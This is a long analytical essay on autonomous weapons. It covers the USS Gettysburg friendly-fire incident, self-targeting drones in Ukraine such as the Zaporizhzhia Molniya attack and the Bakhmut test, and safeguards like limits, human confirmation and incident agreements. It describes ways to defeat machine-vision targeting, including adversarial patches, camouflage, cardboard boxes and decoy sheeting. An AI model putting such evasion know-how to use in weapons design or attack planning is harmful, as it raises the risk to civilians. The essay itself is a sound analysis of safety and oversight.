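In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at American F/A-18F Super Hornet jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier, the carrier had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the rebel movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The crew mistook the jets for more anti-ship missiles.

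The first pilot saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone, until it turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected just before it hit, and both survived. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at another jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile burned out and passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, though even an order after two minutes would have come too late to prevent the launch at the second jet.

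Several technical faults had made the aircraft hard to recognise. The cruiser's data link, which shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. Its radar had reduced coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. Most importantly, the cruiser's IFF was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that the IFF had failed intermittently in several ways during the voyage, but nobody had properly reported this up the chain of command. The watch was also changing at the time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

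The people involved also had little practice working together. In the previous 45 days, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the rest of the carrier's group. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of tankers to refuel the ships. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the night's attack and did not understand when the aircraft would return. Some believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

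The Navy released the investigation in December 2025 with a summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), that blamed inadequate joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The summary did not mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes in the same article. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg, and required new software.

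Faulty equipment caused friendly jets to appear on the screen as "unknown". The crew then concluded that they were enemy missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Investigators held him responsible because other information he had indicated that they were not, and the Navy removed him from command about a month after the accident. But a crew can compensate for a broken IFF system only if it knows that the system is broken.

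The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults across Aegis, not just this one. For comparison, it valued another F/A-18F that the Truman lost later in the same deployment at $60 million.

### The jets lost over Kuwait

People can make the same kind of mistake without an automated battery. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. The first accounts blamed air defences, but later press reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti pilot.

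If those reports are right, one person mistook three friendly aircraft for enemies. This weakens the argument that human errors stay isolated while machines repeat theirs, although a single pilot has only a few missiles and cannot make the same mistake in 50 places at once. The change of explanation also shows that early counts can be unreliable, since a tally of automated air defence failures from the first days would have included three losses that may not belong there.

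### What the accidents have in common

In all the fatal cases and on the Gettysburg, someone was expecting an attack, and incomplete or false information seemed to confirm it. The missing information was often ordinary. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft without IFF if they had known that theirs had failed. The Patriot operator needed to know which mode the battery was in. On the Vincennes, one look at a console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

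Isolation made it harder for operators to fill gaps in their information. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators reported that the missile unit had moved and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator could not get a message through to his command centre and fired without approval. Canada and Ukraine criticised the Iranian account as incomplete.

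Safeguards also tend to fail together, because heavy fighting strains all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship has four safeguards, each of which fails on 10% of ordinary nights. If they fail independently, all four fail on one ordinary night in 10,000. Suppose also that one night in 100 brings heavy fighting, and that each safeguard then fails half the time, so that all four fail on one such night in 16. Nights of heavy fighting would then account for about 86% of the nights on which all four fail and nothing is left to stop a mistake. A navy that measured only each safeguard's average failure rate, 10.4%, and assumed that failures were independent would underestimate the risk of all four failing by a factor of about six.

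Better equipment and better training both reduce that risk, but neither can fully replace the other. Crew members on the Vincennes reported the wrong altitude, and a new IFF system would not have corrected them. The Tornado sent no IFF reply, which a calmer crew could not have changed.

### Errors that nobody counted

Armed forces investigate when a friendly aircraft disappears or an airliner crashes, but they have much less reason to investigate when an operator recognises a false alarm and does not fire. The record therefore includes the cases where human approval failed but few of those where it worked.

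The Patriot accidents prove that crews sometimes accept a wrong classification, but not how often, because accident records leave out the errors that crews catch. Suppose a battery's computer wrongly recommended attacking friendly aircraft 100 times in one war, and the crew rejected 98 of the recommendations. In another war, the computer made only two such recommendations and the crew accepted both. Both accident records would show two aircraft lost, although the first crew caught 98% of the errors and the second caught none.

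Some mistaken attacks also go unnoticed. A missile fired at a false radar track usually hits nothing, and the crew may believe that it destroyed a real target. There may never be an inquiry with access to the weapon's data into errors that kill people on the other side. When there is an inquiry, much of it may remain secret. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report before releasing it.

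The missing cases may be recoverable. Investigators reconstructed the attack by the Vincennes from the ship's tapes, which recorded what the radar detected and which buttons the operators pressed. Similar records from uneventful days could show how often a crew declined to fire on a friendly aircraft, such as the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted.

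## Drones that choose their own targets, in tests and in combat

A small drone with a camera and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars can now do part of the job of a Patriot battery, which needs a large radar, several vehicles and a crew. Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones with machine vision for about two years, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Usually the software takes over only for the last few seconds, after a pilot has marked the target. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and a drone that uses it is semi-autonomous. In 2026, reports emerged that each side had also used drones that chose their own targets.

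### How a drone recognises a target

Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck", "person" and fuel storage tanks as examples of the categories such a network learns. In flight, the network examines each camera image in turn, marks anything that resembles one of its categories and gives each match a score, typically between 0 and 1. The software ignores matches below a set threshold and selects the best of the rest, sometimes after ranking the categories by military value. It then tracks the chosen object from image to image and steers the drone to keep it in view until the drone hits it.

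The score measures how closely an object resembles the training images, not how likely it is to be a legitimate target. A network trained only on military vehicles has no category for an ambulance, so it may give one a high score as a military truck.

The camera's image also shows little detail of a target until the drone is close. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and 640 pixels across covers a width of about 577 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a vehicle 7 metres long appears about 8 pixels wide. At 100 metres it is about 39 pixels wide, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour then reaches it in less than 4 seconds. A sharper camera helps, but a small computer takes longer to process the more detailed images.

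Lowering the threshold lets a drone find more real targets but also more false ones. Even rare false matches add up during a long search. Software that checks 10 pictures a second examines 6,000 in ten minutes. If each picture has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 45%. Developers can reduce this by requiring a match in several pictures in a row, which filters out momentary glitches but not a civilian fuel truck that looks like a military one from every angle.

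### Snow, camouflage and cardboard boxes

Older tests show how much less accurate target recognition can become when images differ from those used in training. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile from one viewing angle. When the Air Force gave it images from a different angle, the program reported about 90% confidence, but only about 25% of its answers were right. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow.

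Claudio Michaelis and colleagues measured the effect more systematically in 2019, using software that recognises objects in street scenes and everyday photographs. When they added simulated snow, fog, blur and other distortions, performance fell to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Altering the style of the training images made the software considerably more robust.

People can also deliberately hide from recognition software. Simen Thys and colleagues showed in 2019 that a person holding a printed pattern could escape a widely used detector. The pattern, designed against that particular detector, cut its alarms to roughly a quarter on their test images. Cruder methods can work too. Scharre has described a test in which eight U.S. Marines tried to approach a camera with software trained to recognise walking people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and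 one dressed as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight.

A drone that misses a real target keeps searching, which can increase the risk to civilians. For example, an area might contain 10 military trucks and 90 civilian ones. In clear weather, the software might accept 90% of the military trucks and 10% of the civilian ones as targets, which is nine of each. If camouflage cut the rate for military trucks to 30% and the rate for civilian trucks stayed the same, the software would accept three military trucks and nine civilian ones. A drone that attacks the first truck it accepts would then have a 75% chance of hitting a civilian one, up from 50%.

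Newer networks should perform better than those of 2019 or 2021, and both armies in Ukraine can retrain theirs on recent combat footage. However, neither army publishes its drones' error rates, so the older tests show which conditions cause errors but not how often current drones make them.

### Trials in Sweden and California

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone belonged to ALMA, a programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stayed connected to the drone throughout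 but did not intervene.

The trial shows that a small aircraft can carry out the whole sequence from search to attack, but one success is very little evidence of reliability. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The drone was also supervised throughout, so the trial did not show what would happen if jamming cut the connection and the software then chose badly.

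Reuters reported in August 2025 that a U.S. Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the first one's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the sea and rescued. A person familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

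The accidents show that a fault in one machine can endanger another within seconds, even when both belong to the same navy and people are standing by to help. They provide no evidence about target recognition, because no boat was choosing a target.

### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. It carried only a camera and a computer, according to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*. Beskrestnov had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, another Russian drone, which he believes Russia uses to train its neural network. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive and has a range of 30 to 60 kilometres, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали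 масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

Five days later, about six drones flew into the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

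The regional administration first counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. That day, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) quoted the administration as saying that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars. Later accounts describe a drone that missed. Both accounts may be right, since several drones took part.

The New York Times published the fullest investigation on 24 August, relying on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting (Outlook India, 2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

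| Question | What investigators found | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone steer or stop the drones? | No antennas on recovered drones and no radio signals from the group | Nobody could intervene after launch |
| Could the software select a target? | A camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer and code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software made the final choice |
| What was the drone trying to hit? | Training to recognise fuel tanks and similar objects | Most likely propane tanks at the station |

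The minicomputer and its code strongly suggest that nobody was controlling the drones. The missing antenna alone does not prove this, because some Russian drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the reporters' photographs were Jetson Orins, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

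What the software did in the last seconds is less certain. The list of target categories shows what the drone could attack, but not which object it had selected, or whether it had selected one at all before it hit the wall. Even without a pilot, it could have been flying to a fixed point. A record of the software's final choice would settle this, but accounts of the investigation do not mention one.

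The findings come from more than one drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials say they also read the minicomputer of a drone used in the attack. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered Molniya with a different computer board, the FlyCore FC-202, so Russia may be flying more than one version.

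### Why the choice of target did not cause the deaths

If the investigators are right, the software chose propane tanks at a petrol station, the kind of object its developers had trained it to attack. ČT24, the Czech public news channel, reports that the training covered several types of civilian object, including fuel tanks and petrol pumps. The drone then failed to reach the tanks because a building was in the way, a flight problem that better target recognition would not have prevented.

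A drone can identify a tank correctly and still fly into a wall, because avoiding obstacles is a separate task. Wind, damage or a badly planned approach could also explain the crash. Remotely piloted drones hit buildings too, although a pilot watching the video might have had time to turn away. Hitting the tanks could have harmed the people nearby even more.

The attack is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons confuse civilians with soldiers, but much better evidence of how little control the operators had left. They had decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they had selected "a target category, not a victim". After launch, they couldn't stop the drone when people came close or correct it when it flew too low.

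People in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and the city has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting is a deliberate distribution shift. If it works, a drone may find nothing to attack or may turn to the next best match, depending on the threshold its developers chose. The people putting up the sheeting have no way to know that threshold.

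### The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian drones may have killed people without human approval in a test in about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the test to New Scientist in a report that Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy whatever they found in a particular area. They sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the test.

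Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody watched the attacks, and artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front, so other weapons could have caused some of the damage. If each quadcopter could attack only once, most of the ten found nothing, missed, hit the same target as another quadcopter, or hit something the later flights did not see.

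The account comes from a maker of such drones, who has a commercial interest in how well they work. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that the account, "if true", is the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine has killed a person on its own decision. Another article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), also calls the account unconfirmed.

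According to Kokhanovskyy, the operators expected to avoid hitting the wrong people only by choosing an area where they assumed everyone would be an enemy. The drones did not have to distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian soldiers or civilians. No one could have recalled them if a Ukrainian patrol had entered the area or a Russian soldier had tried to surrender.

### Drones that hunt other drones

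Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones against the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. In June 2026 its defence ministry described a new generation of interceptors that automate much of the interception. According to Outlook India, the operator of these semi-autonomous drones selects the target and orders the attack, and the drone then guides itself to the Shahed.

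Targets are often easier to recognise in the air than on the ground, since there are fewer objects and the background is plainer. A mistake is also less likely to kill anyone if the target has no crew. But Ukraine flies its own drones and aircraft in the same airspace, and a small drone may have no IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder to mark it as friendly. Debris and interceptors that miss could also hit people on the ground.

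A mass attack increases the pressure to automate the remaining steps. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step. If one operator spent 5 seconds approving each interceptor's attack, the 64th approval would come after 5 minutes and 20 seconds. A Shahed flying at 185 kilometres an hour covers more than 16 kilometres in that time. Adding operators or letting the software approve the attacks would shorten the delay.

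Russia has responded with drones that attack Ukrainian interceptors. Beskrestnov described one that also attacks mobile gun crews, cruises at 260 kilometres an hour and can reach 300. UNIAN reports that it has an analogue video link, which suggests that a pilot flies it. Each side is therefore already developing countermeasures to the other's machines, but a person chooses the target for the known ones, and the adaptation has taken months rather than seconds.

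### The search for a chain reaction

No publicly documented case shows opposing autonomous weapons triggering each other in a series of attacks. The 2003 incident between a Patriot battery and an American F-16 is one of the closest, although the pilot fired the only shot.

Today's drones are also poorly suited to starting a chain reaction, which needs weapons that detect an attack and respond automatically. The Molniya looks for objects on the ground and destroys itself when it attacks, and a basic Shahed does not shoot back at an interceptor. In the earlier model of attack and reply, *R* would be close to zero because one automated attack triggers almost no automated replies. The absence of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about future weapons that can defend themselves and attack repeatedly.

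Secrecy and lost records also weaken the evidence. To recognise a chain reaction, investigators would need to know what each weapon detected, when its software triggered the attack and whether a person had approved it. Armed forces rarely publish such records, which are often destroyed with the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions it is impossible to verify what drones detected, even after a strike. Zaporizhzhia was a partial exception, but only because Russia had left the minicomputers unencrypted, which it can easily change.

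As a rough calculation, if each clash independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance of hearing about none of 28 clashes. If each had a 50% chance, the same would be true of only about four clashes. Small exchanges between cheap drones might easily escape notice. A clash that sank a ship or killed many people would be much harder to hide, although the governments involved might still conceal software's role in it.

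The U.S. Air Force aims to have more than 150 uncrewed jets flying alongside its crewed fighters by the end of the decade, and these could take part in longer exchanges. One of the jets, the Anduril YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, Hindustan Times reports. An opponent who recognised the aircraft would not know which program was flying it.

The Air Force describes the first aircraft it has received as semi-autonomous. In one recent flight, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical instructions, and the drone's software carried them out.

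### Whether the software is reliable enough

Supporters of onboard guidance say it makes attacks more accurate and harder to jam. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. If those figures are right, each hit costs 40% to 78% less.

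Fewer misses could also protect civilians, because each miss may leave an explosive somewhere nobody intended, as happened in Zaporizhzhia. For every three hits, drones with a 20% hit rate miss 12 times on average, while drones with a 75% hit rate miss once. This is a strong argument for last-mile guidance if a person has chosen the right target. It doesn't show that software can choose the target, because better guidance also makes a drone more likely to hit a target selected by mistake.

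Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase could reflect more guided drones as well as better ones. In the ministry's tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Hindustan Times' description of the tests does not mention any civilian vehicles that the drones had to avoid hitting.

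When the Pentagon pressed AI companies in early 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to permit their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for this, although he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical for defence. He was referring to large general-purpose models, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently ran a much narrower program that recognised a few kinds of object. A narrow program is easier to test, but it lacks the general knowledge that might allow it to recognise that people are sheltering beside a building.

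Armed forces are testing full autonomy in combat. Beskrestnov says both Russia and Ukraine are in the early stages, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Ukraine's ministry says a person decides when to use AI guidance, but Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said Ukraine also tested drones that choose their own targets, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. Planners can study a fuel depot and its surroundings before launch because it doesn't move, but a drone looking for vehicles has to assess each one as it finds it.

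## Safeguards and what is known about whether they work

Some safeguards for autonomous weapons are more than a century old. A 1907 Hague treaty required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed their target, and drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Other safeguards are still proposals, including most of those meant to stop opposing weapons from triggering attacks by each other.

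| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Record in use |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration, targets and ammunition | Error | Long |
| Automatic shutdown | Error | Long for mines, with many failures |
| Realistic testing | Error | Long, but weak against rare errors |
| Different software within a fleet | One error in many weapons | Airliners, but no public record for weapons |
| A person who confirms each target | Error, if there is time to check | Good for one American gun, mixed elsewhere |
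| Delays or caps on automatic return fire | Hostile interaction | None public |
| Hotlines | Hostile interaction | Since 1963, for human decisions |
| An agreement on autonomous incidents | Hostile interaction | None, though its model dates from 1972 |

### Limits and automatic shutdown

Limiting where and how long a weapon may search gives it fewer opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose objects that would fool a drone appear at random, averaging one per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. If the drone watches a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres for 4 hours, it has about a 72% chance of meeting at least one. Halving both the radius and the time cuts the chance to about 15%, because the drone then watches a quarter of the area for half as long.

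The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting the types of target for autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can stop being a lawful target before the weapon arrives, but a tank is far less likely to become civilian in that time. The restriction would also rule out targets such as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

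A limit set in software depends on the equipment that measures whether the weapon is within it. If an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, a drone may leave its permitted area while its software still registers a position inside it. A limit on the ammunition loaded is more dependable, because a software fault cannot increase the number of missiles a weapon carries.

Mines provide the longest record of automatic shutdown. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments are also discussing autonomous weapons, limits failures in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Designers can meet the second limit by also making the mine depend on a battery that runs out. If the two mechanisms fail independently,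 the battery can outlast the 120 days in up to 1% of mines without breaching the limit, because 1% of 10% is one in 1,000.

Shutdown has been less reliable in the field than the Pentagon claimed. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have remained. According to a 2002 report by the U.S. General Accounting Office, a contractor found almost 2,000 in one sector of Kuwait. Some may never have armed, which would have made them less dangerous. But the number shows that even a simple timer can have a much higher failure rate in war than in tests.

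An armed drone is harder to stop safely than a mine because it can't just switch off in the air. It has to fly home, land or crash somewhere empty, and each of these requires working navigation, which may be the part that failed.

### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 turns several of these safeguards into requirements. Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as expected, including against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its design must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

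Operators need displays they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon needs further testing when developers change its software or when it will be used in new conditions. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle is not allowed to start choosing its own targets if it loses its radio link.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships. It also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review when the military need is urgent, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. The department doesn't publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever stopped an unsafe weapon.

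*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, says the directive means in practice that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon "when necessary". That reading is generous, because the directive allows weapons that nobody can stop after launch. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch.

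In May 2026 the Lieber Institute's article still described the 2023 version of the directive as the basis of American policy, but other changes have affected how well it works. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 staff to 46. The revised targeting doctrine and the order to prepare an autonomous warfare command, both from 2026, increase the demand for weapons that need such testing. With fewer independent testers and more weapons, each weapon may get less scrutiny even if the rules stay the same.

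Private contracts are a weak safeguard. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected additional contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon's resulting agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. That protection may disappear if the policy changes.

### Different software in one fleet

Every copy of a weapon's software has the same flaws, and more thorough testing cannot guarantee finding them all. An armed force could reduce the risk of one hidden flaw affecting all its weapons by using software from different developers. Airbus took a similar approach with the A320 airliner, which entered service in 1988. Its flight controls use different types of computer running software written by separate teams, so that one mistake should not disable them all.

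The benefit is smaller than it appears, because programmers working separately often make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two American universities had written independently from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Most programs almost never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would have produced. The ring trick that beat several Go programs suggests that learned systems may have the same problem.

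Two programs also need twice as much testing. If testers can run 300,000 trials, finding no errors in a single program rules out error rates above about one in 100,000. If they divide the trials between two programs, finding no errors in either rules out only rates above about one in 50,000 for each. Even if the programs share no flaws, the fleet has two sets of errors, though each affects only half the weapons. In the earlier example of 50 identical weapons that make 300 wrong attacks, an error in one of two programs would cause 150. A military that fears one disastrous day more than several smaller accidents might still choose two programs. No armed force has published evidence of how this works in practice.

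### A person who confirms each target

The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) gun shows how human approval can work at high speed. It is a land version of the Phalanx, and the U.S. Army has used it to defend bases since the Iraq war. A mortar round fired from 3 kilometres away at 45 degrees takes about 25 seconds to land, ignoring air resistance. In that time, the radar has to detect the round and the computer has to calculate its path and aim the gun.

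The C-RAM's software automatically creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, because people could not do the calculations fast enough. An operator then confirms that each target is real before the gun fires. Scharre describes the operator as a fail-safe, who adds a check to the automatic one but does not have to find or aim at the target. Rounds that miss explode in the air, which reduces the danger to people living nearby.

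By the Army's count, these guns destroyed several hundred rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq and Afghanistan without hitting a friendly aircraft. This record is encouraging, but 300 engagements without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1%, and many of them may have happened with no aircraft nearby. The record also does not show how often the operator prevented a mistake that the no-fire zones had missed.

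The value of the second check depends on what the operator can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software fails to protect an aircraft once in 1,000 dangerous situations and that an operator misses one such error in ten. If the two fail independently, the gun endangers an aircraft once in 10,000 situations. But if the operator relies on the same faulty radar track as the software, the risk may remain close to one in 1,000.

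The C-RAM operator answers a narrow question and can prepare for it by following the air traffic around the base. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked such independent information, and the operator of the Patriot that hit the F/A-18 may not have known that the battery was in automatic mode. Approval also becomes a formality when requests arrive too fast or the crew trusts the system too much.

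The gun's default when its operator does nothing also matters. An overwhelmed operator will let some attacks through if the gun needs approval before it fires, and will fail to stop some mistaken shots if it fires unless someone vetoes it. Requiring approval is less dangerous at a base where people have time to take shelter than on a ship, where a single missed interception may kill much of the crew.

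### Slowing automatic return fire

Shooting down an incoming missile destroys an object that is already attacking, while firing at whoever launched it may trigger another reply. A force could therefore let its weapons intercept missiles automatically but make them wait for approval, or for a set delay, before they fire back.

The earlier model of attack and reply shows roughly what a delay could achieve. With 2-second replies, a growing exchange reached about 171 attacks before people stepped in after 20 seconds. If just one side waits 10 seconds before returning fire, the total falls to between 5 and 8, depending on which side attacked first. People then have a much smaller clash to stop, although the delay doesn't make the exchange die out.

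A cap on automatic replies limits the number of attacks even if nobody intervenes quickly. If each side's weapons may make three automatic replies before a person has to renew their permission, a false alarm can lead to at most seven attacks, including the first. The cap must apply to each side's whole force, because 50 weapons with separate caps of three could still make 150 replies.

Yet one side cannot end an exchange of fire just by pausing. Missiles that its opponent has already launched keep coming. The opponent's other weapons may react to radars, aircraft or warships that have not fired, so they may keep attacking a force that has stopped shooting. The opponent's software cannot reliably distinguish a pause from a lack of ammunition, and its commanders may suspect a trick. Jamming may also prevent the order to pause from reaching some units. Meanwhile, the side that paused is taking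 losses without firing back, which puts its leaders under pressure to resume. A stock exchange can avoid these problems because it halts every trader at once.

Opposing forces could agree in advance on a signal that makes both sides' weapons hold fire. They would need to prevent outsiders from faking it, and each side would have to trust the other not to use the pause to move its launchers. There is no public record of any armed forces using such a signal, or a delay or cap on automatic return fire, to control an exchange between autonomous weapons.

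### Hotlines and incident agreements

Hotlines have a track record. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages between them had moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. It helped in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that aircraft from an American carrier were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was entering the war.

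The line was fast enough because people were deciding what to do about the aircraft. A call can't interrupt weapons that respond to each other within seconds, though it may help stop the fighting from spreading afterwards. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

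Rules of behaviour can take effect before anyone has to make a decision. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, after years in which their ships and aircraft had collided and made mock attacks on each other. The agreement required crews to keep a safe distance and signal their movements, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or other weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss violations. According to often-quoted American figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year soon after the agreement.

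Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of that fall. The agreement also could not prevent a deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, though neither side opened fire.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near those of other countries, which would make them easier to predict. In the earlier example of drones over a strait, one country's drones approach closely and the other's respond with a targeting radar. A rule against either action would remove the trigger. A voluntary code that 21 navies adopted in 2014 already tells commanders to avoid pointing fire-control radars at ships and aircraft they meet.

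Governments have not adopted an autonomous incidents agreement. The naval agreement it is modelled on dealt with behaviour that both sides' crews could see and officers could discuss afterwards. A ship that comes too close is visible whether a person or a program is steering it, but a rule about what software may do before it fires would be much harder to check. The most practical starting point may therefore be limits on distance, speed and radar use, which do not require either side to reveal its code.

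### The Red Cross and American cases

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The treaty would also limit where, when, for how long and on what scale armed forces may use other autonomous weapons, and what they may attack with them. The ICRC's legal argument for banning unpredictable weapons resembles Scharre's argument about control. Attackers have a duty to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, but they cannot do so with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, and after launch they may be unable to correct it.

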